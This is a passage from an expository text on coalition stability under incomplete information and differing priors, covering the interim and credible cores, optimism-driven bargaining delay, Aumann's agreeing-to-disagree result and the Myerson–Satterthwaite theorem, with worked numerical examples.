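The interim test uses pooled information, even though nobody has to disclose anything, because agents can learn from each other's consent to a contract. Suppose the members of S could earn more in some event I than the old contract gives them. They can write a new contract that pays each of them a little more in I and much less in every other state. A member whose own information rules out I will refuse, so if everybody accepts, they all know that I has occurred. When agents are risk-neutral and everyone eventually sees the state, this inference therefore gives the same result as Wilson's fine core.

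The ex post core is contained in the interim core, which is contained in the ex ante core. If the ex post inequalities hold in every state, averaging them over the states in I gives the interim inequalities, and averaging those gives the ex ante ones. The founders' contracts show that both inclusions can be strict. Equal thirds is stable only ex ante. The contract that guarantees the scientist 40 is stable ex ante and interim but not ex post, because the backer and the president would leave after a flop.

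The nesting can fail when agents are risk-averse, as Ieong and Shoham note of their five-state example. It fails, for instance, if the original contract is changed so that in state 5 agent 1 receives 3 and agent 2 receives 4. At the interim stage, agent 2 knows whether state 5 has occurred, so it faces no risk and the two have nothing to gain from a new contract. Ex ante, however, agent 2 faces a payoff of either 3 or 4, which it values at about 3.17, while agent 1 expects 3.8. Both would rather fix agent 2's payoff at 3.18 in every state, which would leave agent 1 with 3.82 on average. The contract is interim stable but not ex ante stable, because agent 2 can insure itself only before it learns whether state 5 has occurred.

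The inequalities in these tests are linear, but there can be a great many of them. With 20 agents there are about a million coalitions, and the ex ante test needs one inequality for each. If each agent also knows one private yes-or-no fact, a coalition of k agents can tell 2^k events apart, and the interim test needs 3^20 − 1 inequalities, about 3.5 billion. Ieong and Shoham left finding more compact descriptions and faster algorithms as an open problem.

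### What a breakaway group can believe

All these contracts pay according to the state, so everyone must eventually be able to verify it. That is reasonable when the state is whether a product has sold, but less so for the carpenter, the painter and the stone mason, whose revenue depends on skills that each knows only about himself. If a house sells badly, the others may never find out whether the carpenter did poor work or the market was weak. They then can't write a contract that punishes the carpenter for overstating his skill, and he may have a reason to overstate it.

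Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, ask what coalition members can infer about each other's private information when nobody will be able to verify it. They compare two economies in which one trader knows the state and wants to break an existing agreement together with a less informed partner. In the first economy, only the informed trader owns any of a second good, and it offers half a unit of that good for 0.6 units of the first good. The partner can believe the offer because a trader without the information would have none of the second good to offer. The second economy has only one good. The informed trader can announce the state and ask for a small transfer, but it would want the same transfer in another state. In that other state, the partner would give up an agreement worth 2 units and end up with less than 1, so the partner has good reason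 to refuse. Under the coarse core, the believable offer could not break the agreement, while under the fine core the doubtful one could.

Their *credible core* lies between the two. A coalition may act on an event if three conditions hold. Every member must expect to gain, given its own information and the event. No member may gain by misreporting within the event. No agent whose private information places it outside the event may gain by pretending to be inside. The third condition allows the others to believe an agent's claim to be inside the event.

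One of their examples has a seller, to whom an object is worth nothing, and two buyers. The first buyer values the object at 10 or 5 and the second at 6 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoffs to the first buyer, the second buyer and the seller, in that order, under two possible agreements:

| First buyer's value | Second buyer's value | Agreement A | Agreement B |
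|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4, 1, 5 | 4, 1, 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 6, 0, 4 | 5, 0, 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 0, 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |

Under agreement A, a first buyer who values the object at 10 expects a payoff of 5, and the seller facing such a buyer expects 4.5. Both would gain by leaving out the second buyer and trading at a price of 4.7. But a first buyer who values the object at 5 gets nothing under the agreement, so that buyer would also offer 4.7. The seller receives 5 from the agreement when facing that buyer, so it can't safely accept 4.7. Agreement A is in the credible core but not in the fine core.

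Under agreement B, the high-value buyer expects 4.5 and the seller expects 5, so the buyer can offer 5.1. A buyer who values the object at 5 would not pay that much, so the seller can infer that it faces the high-value buyer, and it accepts. Agreement B is therefore in the coarse core but not in the credible core.

If the buyers' values later became public, the seller could accept 4.7 on condition that a buyer who had lied would lose everything. Dutta and Vohra show that in that case the credible core is identical to the fine core. Whether Ieong and Shoham's interim test is too demanding therefore depends largely on what the agents can verify once the work is done.

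Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, derived the same two cores from a model of voting. A coalition's members vote on whether to replace the existing agreement with a new one, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. A member's vote matters only when all the others accept, so a rational voter considers what their acceptance would imply about the state. An agreement is *resilient* if no such vote has an equilibrium in which the members replace it. The resilient agreements form the fine core if private information eventually becomes public, and the credible core if it doesn't. The credible core's conditions therefore follow from how rational agents would vote, which makes it look less like an arbitrary compromise.

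In these votes, however, no agent proposes the new contract, whereas in a negotiation somebody has to. *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability* (Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano, 2022) shows that this difference matters, with an example that works like a trade in gloves, which are useful only in pairs. Agent 2 has two left gloves. Agent 1 has either a complete pair or two right gloves, and only agent 1 knows which. The proposed contract gives each agent a pair if agent 1 has two right gloves. If agent 1 already has a pair, the contract breaks it up and leaves both agents with nothing usable.

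If agent 1 has a complete pair, it has no reason to propose this contract. But if agent 2 believes that any such proposal comes from an agent with a pair, agent 2 has nothing to gain by accepting. If agent 2 refuses, agent 1 gains nothing by proposing even when it has two right gloves, and the agents can miss a trade that would benefit both. Agent 2 can avoid this problem by proposing the contract itself. It risks nothing by doing so, because agent 1 will accept if it has two right gloves and refuse otherwise.

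Which agreements survive therefore depends largely on what agents believe after an unexpected proposal. Kamishiro and colleagues study this in a game in which agents first settle on an agreement and one of them may then propose another. They assume that private information eventually becomes public. If agents keep their original beliefs after an unexpected proposal, every agreement that survives in equilibrium is in the coarse core. If they instead update their beliefs by considering which agents would gain from the proposal, every surviving agreement is in the fine core. A designer who knows how the agents update therefore has a reason to choose between Wilson's two cores.

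Agents can also learn from the agreement they already have. Liu (2023), in *Cooperative Analysis of Incomplete Information*, gives the example of an insurance market in which high-risk and low-risk customers choose different policies. A competing insurer can use these choices to tell the groups apart and offer each group full coverage at a suitable price, which breaks up the original arrangement. Liu therefore requires an agent's beliefs about a possible departure to be consistent with both the outcome everyone has observed and its partners' willingness to leave. A stricter version also requires the partners to remain willing after each has drawn the same kind of inference about the others.

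## When agents disagree about what the group will earn

An agent can't always assume that a partner's estimate differs from its own because the partner has better information. In Ketchpel's model, agent A expects the coalition of A and B to earn v_A(AB), agent B expects v_B(AB), and the coalition may earn a third amount, v(AB). An optimistic agent may then promise its partner a share larger than everything the coalition earns, and somebody has to bear the shortfall.

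### Finding a contract that both accept

Suppose A and B can each earn 30 alone. A correctly expects their joint project to earn 80, but B expects only 45. Both are risk-neutral, and neither changes its estimate when it hears the other's. Under an equal split, A expects 40 and B expects 22.5, so B refuses.

No other percentage split works either. To do as well as it would alone, A needs 30/80 of the earnings, or 37.5 per cent, and B needs 30/45, or 66.7 per cent. Together they need 104.2 per cent. In general, if the agents can earn a and b alone, they can find an acceptable split only if

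a / v_A(AB) + b / v_B(AB) ≤ 1.

A fixed payment solves the problem. If A promises to pay B an amount w whatever the project earns, B's low estimate no longer matters, and B accepts any w of at least 30. A expects to keep 80 − w and wants at least 30, so it accepts any w up to 50. At w = 40, each expects to gain 10. A fixed payment from B to A would fail, because B would offer at most 15. The agent with the higher estimate therefore has to bear the risk, and Ketchpel designed an auction that selects this agent and sets the payment.

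A could instead share some of the risk with B by paying it a fixed 27 plus a tenth of the earnings. B values this offer at 31.5, and A expects to keep 45. The agents disagree about the earnings as much as before, so whether their disagreement blocks the deal depends on the form of the contract.

However, a contract that both agents accept can still be a mistake. If the project had earned 45, as B expected, the two together would have earned 15 less than they could have apart. With w = 40, B would still have gained 10, but A would have kept only 5. B also has to consider whether A can pay. If the project earned only 25 and A had no other money, B would receive at most 25, which is less than it could earn alone.

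### When optimists abandon a good agreement

The three founders of the technology company earn 20 each alone, 50 in any pair and 90 together, so the equal split is stable. Now suppose they all know what a founder earns alone and what all three earn together, but each believes that any pair they join would earn 65.

However the 90 is divided, at least one pair receives 60 or less. Given these beliefs, that pair would block the division, although a pair would really earn only 50. If the scientist and the backer left the equal split, each would expect 32.5 but get 25, and the president would get 20 instead of 30.

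The founders can get into this position even if each correctly estimates what the other two would earn as a pair. The scientist then believes that the other two would earn 50 together and that either of them would earn 65 with the scientist. The three pairs' earnings add up to 180, which is just low enough for one stable agreement, with 40 for the scientist and 25 for each of the others. By the same calculation, the backer and the president each conclude that the only stable agreement gives them 40. All three believe that a stable agreement exists, but their demands add up to 120.

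Fixed payments make this problem worse. Suppose only the scientist is optimistic. If a departing pair could only split its earnings by percentage, nobody would leave the equal split, because the scientist would want more than 46 per cent and its partner more than 60 per cent. But with fixed payments, the scientist can guarantee the backer 31 and expect to keep 34. The backer can rely on this offer even if it expects the pair to earn only 50, since that would cover the payment. The only division that survives such offers gives the scientist 40 and the other two 25 each. The scientist's mistaken belief earns it an extra 10 if the others give in. If they refuse and it leaves with the backer on those terms, it keeps only 19.

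### Betting on the outcome

Disagreement can also make a contract more attractive. Suppose again that the company earns 120 if its product sells and 60 if it flops, and that the scientist gives the product an 80 per cent chance of selling, the backer 50 per cent and the president 20 per cent. They start with a contract that gives each of them a third. The president then agrees to pay the scientist 10 if the product sells, and the scientist agrees to pay the president 10 if it flops. The scientist expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The president, who thinks a flop is 80 per cent likely, also expects to gain 6. If the scientist and the president each pay the backer 1 whether the product sells or flops, all three prefer the new contract to equal thirds.

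They would gain twice as much from a bet of 20 and ten times as much from a bet of 100, whatever contract they start from. So if risk-neutral agents can promise unlimited amounts, the grand coalition can improve on every contract, and no contract is stable. This happens whenever two agents assign different probabilities to the same state.

A limit on losses can restore stability. Suppose that nobody's payoff can fall below zero. The founders could then agree that the scientist and the backer get 60 each if the product sells, and that the president gets all 60 if it flops. By their own probabilities, the scientist, the backer and the president value this contract at 48, 30 and 48. The three cannot rewrite it so that all of them gain, because the scientist has nothing left to give up if the product flops and the president has nothing left to give up if it sells. A pair that left would have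 only 50 to divide in either state. For the scientist or the president to expect more than 48 from leaving, the other member of the pair would have to accept less than 10 in either state, and would refuse. The contract is therefore stable.

The valuations add up to 126 only because of what the founders believe about the odds. If the odds are in fact even, each founder averages 30, the same as under equal thirds, but faces a much larger risk.

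Risk aversion also limits how much agents bet. Two agents with sure payoffs might bet at even odds on success, which one considers 80 per cent likely and the other 20 per cent. If both have exponential utility with a = 0.05, as the backer did when it considered a project with the scientist alone, each stakes ln 4 / (2a), or about 13.9. Each values this bet as much as a certain gain of about 4.5. With a = 0.2, each would stake only about 3.5.

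Litigants sometimes sign contracts of this kind. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) describes "high-low" agreements, under which a defendant makes a large payment if it loses in court and a small one if it wins. Prescott, Spier and Yoon showed in 2010 that such a contract can be the best choice for optimists who dislike risk, even though they still pay for a trial, because it lets them bet on the verdict without risking an extreme award.

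### Testing stability with individual beliefs

Grabisch and Lorenzini allow each agent to have its own *belief function*, which can leave some probability uncommitted. For example, the scientist might assign 50 per cent to success and 20 per cent to a flop, and leave 30 per cent uncommitted because it has no basis for dividing it. The scientist values a contract by counting the uncommitted part toward whichever outcome pays it less, so equal thirds is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 to it.

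This caution can prevent betting. Suppose the president assigns 20 per cent to success and 50 per cent to a flop, and also leaves 30 per cent uncommitted. If both agents start from sure payoffs, the scientist gives a bet on success a 50 per cent chance of winning and the president gives a bet on a flop the same chance, so no odds would lead both to expect a gain.

For such games, Grabisch and Lorenzini proved a condition that every stable contract meets. In every coalition S, at least one member must believe that the contract pays S at least as much as S could earn by leaving. That member values the contract's payments favorably, counting its uncommitted probability toward the better outcome, and values what S could earn cautiously. If member j has ordinary probabilities, the condition is

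E_j[v(S)] ≤ E_j[Σ c_i],

where c_i is what the contract pays agent i, the sum runs over the members of S, and E_j is the average according to j.

The reason is easiest to see with ordinary probabilities. Suppose every member of S thinks that S would earn more on average than the contract pays it. The members can leave, pay each member what the old contract promised, and equally divide the difference between S's earnings and those payments in each state. The difference may be negative in some states, but each member expects it to be positive on average, so they all want to leave.

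The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as equal thirds shows. Under that contract, any pair receives 80 if the product sells and 40 if it flops. The scientist expects this to average 72 and the backer expects 60, both above the 50 that a pair could earn by leaving. Every pair includes the scientist or the backer, so every pair meets the condition, as do the individual founders and the whole company. But the scientist and the president can do better by leaving together, as long as they can find out later whether such a product sells. They can agree that the scientist gets all 50 if it does and the president gets all 50 if it doesn't. Each expects 40 from this deal, whereas under equal thirds the scientist expects 36 and the president 24. The condition doesn't rule out this departure because it depends only on the pair's total payoff, which a bet between the two doesn't change.

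When the agents share a common prior that is an ordinary probability distribution, the condition is both necessary and sufficient, and it becomes the comparison of expected values that Ieong and Shoham used. Grabisch and Lorenzini could not find such a condition for agents without a common prior.

### How optimism delays agreement

Agents may also disagree about how well they will do if they keep negotiating. Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* models two risk-neutral agents who divide a dollar. In each round, one agent, chosen at random, makes an offer, which the other accepts or rejects. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of the dollar by δ, a number between 0 and 1. In the last round, the agent making the offer can take everything, because the other gets nothing by refusing.

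Suppose one round remains after the current one, and agent i gives itself probability p_i of making the last offer. It expects δp_i from waiting, so it won't accept less now. The two agents have only one dollar to meet both demands, and they wait if

δ(p₁ + p₂) > 1.

With a common prior, the probabilities add up to 1 and the agents never wait. If each gives itself an 80 per cent chance and δ is 0.9, the probabilities add up to 1.6, and δ times that sum is 1.44. Because this is more than 1, they wait and lose a tenth of the dollar, even though both knew from the start that this would happen.

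It may seem that agents who remain this optimistic would keep waiting in a longer negotiation. Yildiz found the opposite. Take four rounds, with δ = 0.6 and two agents who are each certain of making every offer:

1. In round 4, whoever makes the offer takes the whole dollar.
2. In round 3, each agent expects 0.6 from waiting. The demands add up to 1.2, so they don't agree.
3. In round 2, both know that refusing means waiting two rounds, which leaves each expecting 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The agent making the offer gives the other 0.36 and keeps 0.64.
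4. In round 1, each expects 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 from waiting. The demands add up to 0.768, so they agree immediately.

An agent who has to satisfy an optimistic partner can't keep much more than the partner gets. The agent therefore gains too little from making the offer in round 2 to justify waiting for it.

The argument extends to longer negotiations. Let S_t be the sum of what the two agents expect at the start of round t, and let y = p₁ + p₂ − 1 measure their optimism. If they would agree in round t, then

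S_t = 1 + y(1 − δS_{t+1}).

With optimistic agents, S_{t+1} is at least 1 and y is at most 1, so S_t is at most 2 − δ. Discounting S_t to the previous round gives at most δ(2 − δ) = 1 − (1 − δ)², which is less than 1. So if the agents would agree in one round, they would also agree in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Lasting optimism can delay an agreement only when the negotiation is short.

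Yildiz's theorem concerns optimism about shares in a future agreement, so agents may still wait if they are optimistic about an outside option they expect to take. This exception matters in coalition formation, where an agent's outside option is often a place in another coalition.

Adding a third agent can also bring back the delay. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, studied the same kind of negotiation with more agents, all of whom must accept an offer. In one example, three agents have five rounds, δ is 0.57, and each is certain of making every offer. They don't agree in round 4. In round 3, the agent making the offer has to give each of the other two 0.325 and keeps 0.35. In round 2, the others accept 0.57 × 0.35 = 0.20 each, so the agent making the offer keeps 0.60. In round 1, each of the three therefore expects 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34 from waiting. These amounts add up to slightly more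 than a dollar, so the agents don't agree until round 2 and lose 43 per cent of the dollar's value.

Ali showed that such delays can occur in arbitrarily long negotiations when δy > 1, where y is again the sum of the agents' probabilities minus 1. Two agents can't meet this condition, because their y is at most 1. Three agents with δ = 0.9 meet it only if the chances they give themselves average more than 70 per cent, over twice the one third that a common prior would allow. In Ali's simulations, three agents who each claimed a 90 per cent chance lost a tenth of the dollar at δ = 0.9, and seven such agents lost 49 per cent at δ = 0.8. The loss almost disappears when the agents can make offers in quick succession. Ali also found that majority voting can be more efficient than unanimity, because fewer optimists have to accept the offer.

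Unlike in the models so far, agents in Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* learn during the negotiation, updating their beliefs as they see who gets to make offers. Each expects events to prove it right and its partner to give in, so even two agents have a reason to wait. For example, one agent starts as though it had already made 7 of 10 offers, and the other as though it had made 8 of 10. The probabilities they give themselves of making the next offer add up to 1.5. With δ = 0.99, Yildiz's bounds, as corrected in *Bargaining with Optimism*, imply that they wait roughly 5 to 12 rounds and lose between 5 and 11 per cent of the dollar. When they finally agree on a split, their probabilities still add up to more than 1.2, but their beliefs have become too firm for them to persuade each other by waiting. For the same reason, agents who start with very firm beliefs agree at once.

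Some evidence for this explanation comes from the courts. Yildiz reports that Watanabe (2006) fitted a model of optimism and learning to data on malpractice cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at an estimated 96 per cent and defendants put it at 30 per cent, while the actual rate was about 50 per cent. If both sides were risk-neutral and expected no further information, they could settle only if their combined legal costs were at least 66 per cent of the award. The model predicted an average delay of 6.6 quarters, and the actual average was 7.4. However, Watanabe inferred these beliefs from a model that allows for optimism and did not measure them directly. Farber and Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism alone could not explain why parties settle more often when an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator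 can set any award.

A better contract might also remove the delay. Yıldız showed in *Bargaining over risky assets* that immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium if the agents can write every Pareto-optimal contract, meaning every contract that can't be changed to make one agent better off without making another worse off. Two agents who disagree about the future can then include a bet on it in their contract and start work.

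### Whether disagreement survives discussion

The scientist and the president might tell each other their estimates. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and don't reveal it to each other.

The proof uses the set of states that the two agents' common knowledge leaves open. This set is made up of whole information sets of the scientist. If the scientist's estimate is common knowledge, it has the same value q in each of them, so the prior probability of success given this set is also q. The same argument applies to the president, whose estimate must therefore also be q.

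Aumann gives the example of two people who consider every bias of a coin equally likely. Each sees one toss. The first sees heads and assigns probability ⅔ to heads on the next toss, while the second sees tails and assigns ⅓. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to ½. If each had seen several tosses and didn't know how many the other had seen, they might have to exchange estimates several times.

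Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make agents agree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely states, and the product sells only in states 1 and 4. The scientist knows only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the president knows only whether it is state 4. In state 1, the scientist puts the chance of success at ½ and the president puts it at ⅓, and each can work out the other's estimate. If the president says "⅓" aloud, the scientist already knew that estimate, but now everyone knows that everyone has ruled out state 4. In state 3, the scientist would therefore be certain that the product won't sell. When the scientist says the estimate is still ½, the president can rule out state 3 and moves to ½ as well.

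People often continue to disagree after a long discussion, and Aumann acknowledged that this might be evidence against common priors. He didn't consider it conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Yildiz gives such disagreement as one reason to study agents with different priors, and also cites surveys and laboratory evidence of self-serving beliefs.

Lederman questions this inference in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's proof also assumes that certain facts are common knowledge: which prior the agents share, that both update it by the rule of conditional probability, that they know what they know, and that they learn only true things. Lederman shows that if any one of these facts is true but not common knowledge, agents with a common prior can still openly disagree. For example, the scientist may reason perfectly well,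 but the president may not be sure of this. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a lasting disagreement that the founders started from different priors.

Agents also have a reason to be dishonest when they negotiate. In Yildiz's bargaining model, an agent gets a larger share when the others believe it is more optimistic, so a confident forecast may be only a bargaining tactic. This is a problem for Aumann's exchange, which works only if the agents trust each other's reports.

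An offer to bet can help show whether agents disagree because they have different evidence or because they have different priors. Agents who share a prior and reason carefully will refuse the offer, because it suggests that the other side has evidence that they would lose the bet. Economists call results of this kind no-trade theorems. An agent who accepts a large bet knowing exactly why the other side offered it probably has a different prior from the other side, or at least believes that the other side is reasoning badly.

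### Guessing how outsiders will respond

An agent who considers leaving may also have to guess what the remaining agents will do, because outsiders can often affect what a coalition earns. If two of three competing companies merge and raise their prices, the third can earn more as well.

Suppose three agents earn 90 together and divide it equally, so each gets 30. An agent who leaves earns 20 if the other two separate, but 40 if they stay together. It expects 20 + 20q from leaving, where q is the probability it assigns to their staying together, so it leaves if q is more than ½. Researchers have often simply assumed what the agent believes. Under the *γ-conjecture*, the others all separate, so the agent stays. Under the *δ-conjecture*, they form a single coalition, so it leaves. Under the more pessimistic *α-conjecture*, they do whatever hurts the departing agent most, which here also means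 separating.

In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let a departing coalition assign any probabilities to the ways outsiders might regroup. They studied games in which coalitions of the same size earn the same amount and mergers among outsiders benefit everyone else. In these games, an equal split remains stable as the number of agents grows if two conditions hold. First, in a three-agent game, an agent who leaves alone must think it sufficiently unlikely that the other two will stay together. Second, as more agents join, potential leavers must give less weight to the outsiders forming a few large groups. They justify the second condition on the grounds that many people are hard to coordinate. When mergers among outsiders hurt everyone else, potential leavers must instead give less weight to the outsiders splitting into many small groups.

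These beliefs can be wrong. In the example, the equal split may hold only because each agent wrongly expects the other two to separate if it leaves. Once one agent has left and the other two have stayed together, that expectation no longer deters agents from leaving. The model also gives each coalition a single set of beliefs, although two agents planning to leave together may disagree about how the rest will respond.

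## Why agents misstate their costs and abilities

Agents could avoid many of these problems by telling each other what they know. But an agent's report about itself also affects how much it receives. An agent that claims a high cost can ask for more compensation, and its partners often cannot check the claim.

Suppose a joint project pays 1 and needs two agents. Each agent knows its own cost of taking part, but knows only that its partner's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The costs are independent, the agents are risk-neutral, and both get nothing if they don't go ahead. The project is worthwhile when the two costs add up to at most 1. If the agents went ahead in exactly those cases, their expected combined gain would be 1/6.

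Under one simple rule, each agent reports its cost, and the two go ahead if the reports add up to at most 1. Each then receives its reported cost plus half of what is left. If both report honestly, they always make the right choice and share the gain equally.

But an agent with an honest partner does better by exaggerating its cost. An agent whose cost is 0.25 gains 0.14 on average if it reports that cost truthfully and 0.19 if it reports 0.5. The lie raises its gain from 0.175 to 0.3 when the partner's cost is 0.4, but when the partner's cost is 0.6, it stops a project that would have gained them 0.15 together.

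The partner has the same temptation. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied an equivalent game between a buyer and a seller. In its equilibrium, an agent with cost c reports 1/4 + 2c/3, so an agent with no cost reports 1/4. The agents then go ahead only when their true costs total at most 3/4. Their expected gain falls by about 16 per cent, from 1/6 to 9/64.

### Why no other rule does better

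A better rule can't eliminate this loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. Their theorem also covers the joint project if we treat the first agent's cost as the seller's valuation and 1 minus the second agent's cost as the buyer's.

The theorem concerns rules that meet three requirements. They are voluntary, so an agent that knows its cost never expects to lose by taking part. They are self-financing, so the agents' payments add up to what the project earns. And they are *incentive compatible*, so no agent gains by misreporting. Any limit on incentive-compatible rules also applies to every negotiation, including those in which agents misstate their costs. This is because a mediator could ask the agents for their costs and then negotiate for them exactly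 as they would have, which would leave them no reason to lie to the mediator.

Compare an agent with another whose cost is slightly higher. The first can copy the second's report, receive the same payments and save the difference in cost whenever the project goes ahead. To keep it honest, the rule must give it at least that much extra. An agent's expected gain U therefore has to rise as its cost falls, at a rate equal to its chance of going ahead. If the agents always make the right choice, an agent with cost x goes ahead with probability 1 − x, so

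U(c) = U(1) + ∫ from c to 1 of (1 − x) dx = U(1) + (1 − c)²/2.

Participation is voluntary, so U(1) can't be negative. The last term averages 1/6, so each agent must expect at least 1/6, and the two together at least 1/3. But the project gives them an average total gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute another 1/6 on average.

An agent's *information rent* is the extra it receives for revealing a low cost. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two agents' rents equal, on average, their total cost in the cases where they go ahead. The project's gain, which is 1 minus the total cost, has to cover these rents, so the total cost can average at most 1/2 in those cases. It would average 2/3 if the agents accepted every worthwhile project, so they have to reject some.

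They should therefore give up the most expensive of the worthwhile projects, which yield the least and raise the average cost the most. If they accept projects with total costs up to k, the average is 2k/3, so k can be at most 3/4. The agents in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game stop at the same limit.

| Arrangement | The agents go ahead when | Probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both costs | the costs add up to at most 1 | 1/2 | 0.167 |
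| Best voluntary rule | the costs add up to at most 3/4 | 9/32 | 0.141 |
| Each gets half of the 1, and either can refuse | each cost is at most 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| One agent makes a final offer | the other accepts the offer | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| An organizer maximizes its own profit | the costs add up to at most 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.083 |

The profit-seeking organizer causes the largest loss and takes half of the gain that remains. The fixed equal split preserves three quarters of the possible gain, even though the agents don't need to report costs or know the probabilities. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information reduces the possible gains of a buyer and a seller by at most half if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

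The best rule also requires the agents to accept its outcome without negotiating again. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) points out that in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, there is a 7/32 probability that the offers reveal a worthwhile deal but the rules forbid it. The agents would then want to negotiate again. If they expect this from the start, they have more reason to exaggerate the first time.

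The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that the project is worthwhile. If neither cost could exceed 0.5, the agents could always go ahead and split the earnings equally. The theorem also requires costs that can take any value in a range. If each cost were either 0.2 or 0.9, an equal split that either agent could refuse would be efficient, because the agents would go ahead exactly when both costs were low. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example and note that it no longer works if intermediate values have even a small probability. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the agents' private information is correlated. Garratt and Pycia found in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it is also possible if the agents are risk-averse enough.

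### Paying agents to be honest

To remove the incentive to lie, an organizer could pay each agent 1 minus the other agent's reported cost whenever the project goes ahead. Economists call these Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. An agent's report affects whether the project goes ahead but not how much the agent receives if it does. Each agent wants the project to go ahead when the payment covers its cost, and an honest report produces that decision whatever the other agent reports, so the agents don't need to know any probabilities.

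But the payments exceed what the project earns. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.5, the agents receive 0.5 and 0.8, or 1.3 in total, and the organizer is short by 0.3. This deficit equals the project's gain, because the project produces the gain once but both agents receive all of it on top of their costs. The expected deficit is therefore the expected gain, 1/6. With n agents, it is n − 1 times the expected gain.

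Entry fees can't cover the deficit if participation is voluntary. An agent with a cost of 1 expects to gain nothing and would refuse any fee, and the organizer can't tell which agents have high costs. Ausubel and colleagues use this to prove the theorem a second way. They show that any efficient and incentive-compatible rule gives agents the same expected payoffs as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments with some fixed fee, so if no acceptable fee covers the deficit, no other such rule can either.

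### When many agents must agree

Information rents are a bigger problem in larger groups. Suppose a project needs all n agents and earns 0.6 per agent, with costs again spread evenly from 0 to 1. As the group grows, the average cost settles near 0.5, so the project is increasingly likely to be worthwhile. But its earnings must cover both the costs and an equal amount of rent, so across the cases where the project goes ahead, the average cost per agent can be at most 0.3. The average cost in a large group is almost never that low, so the project rarely goes ahead.

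| Number of agents | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Chance that they go ahead under the best voluntary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 3.4% |

If a large group nearly always went ahead with the project, an agent could claim a cost close to 1 with little risk of stopping it. The group would have to pay every agent almost 1 to keep them honest, but it has only 0.6 per agent.

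Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a general version of this result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. They consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where agents have independent private values. Under mild conditions, the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the number of agents grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

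Adding agents reduces exaggeration if the agents can replace each other. Ausubel and colleagues report that Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams found this in markets with m buyers and m sellers, where traders' exaggerations shrink at least as fast as 1/m and the resulting loss at least as fast as 1/m². A trader who asks for too much loses the deal to a competitor. An agent forming a coalition therefore has good reason to look for several candidates for each role.

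A large group can also succeed if only some of its members have to act. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that can neither pay their members nor force them to act. Suppose three of ten people must act for an event to happen. Each of the ten values the event at 0.5 and has a private cost of acting between 0 and 1. The group could pick three at random. Everyone would accept this in advance, since even a person with a cost of 1 has an expected cost of only 0.3. But once picked, anyone with a cost above 0.5 would refuse.

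Battaglini and Palfrey propose that the group first ask who is willing to act. If enough people volunteer, it picks the required number at random, and otherwise nobody acts. As the group's size n grows, its chance of success approaches 1 if the number of people it needs grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and 0 if that number grows faster. So if the group becomes a thousand times larger, the number of active members it needs can grow by a factor of somewhat less than a hundred.

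### Committing early and sharing ownership

The agents can avoid the loss if they sign a binding contract before they learn their costs. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed payments for this case in 1979. In the two-agent project, the agents split the earnings equally if they go ahead. Each also receives r(1 − r)/2 from its partner, where r is the recipient's reported cost. This is the partner's expected gain from its half of the earnings, given that report. Each agent therefore takes account of how its report affects its partner and does best by reporting its true cost. The agents pay only each other, so the contract needs no outside money.

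Before learning its cost, each agent expects to gain 1/12, so both are willing to sign the contract. An agent that then learns its cost is c expects to gain (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if c is above about 0.59. An agent with a cost that high would want to leave, and the contract fails if it can. The agents also have to agree on the probabilities, because the payments depend on them.

A second solution relies on who owns what at the start. Both agents in the project want to overstate their costs. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) consider partners who jointly own an asset and want to give all of it to whoever values it most. A partner that expects to sell its share wants to overstate how much it values the asset, while one that expects to buy wants to understate it. A partner that owns half the asset and values it moderately doesn't know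 whether it will buy or sell, so it has little to gain by lying.

Cramton and colleagues assume that the partners' values are independent and follow the same distribution. They prove that equal partners can then always find a voluntary, self-financing and efficient way to dissolve the partnership, and that a sole owner and its potential buyers never can. For two partners with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ownership shares s₁ and s₂, the condition is

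s₁² + s₂² ≤ 2/3,

so neither may own more than about 79 per cent.

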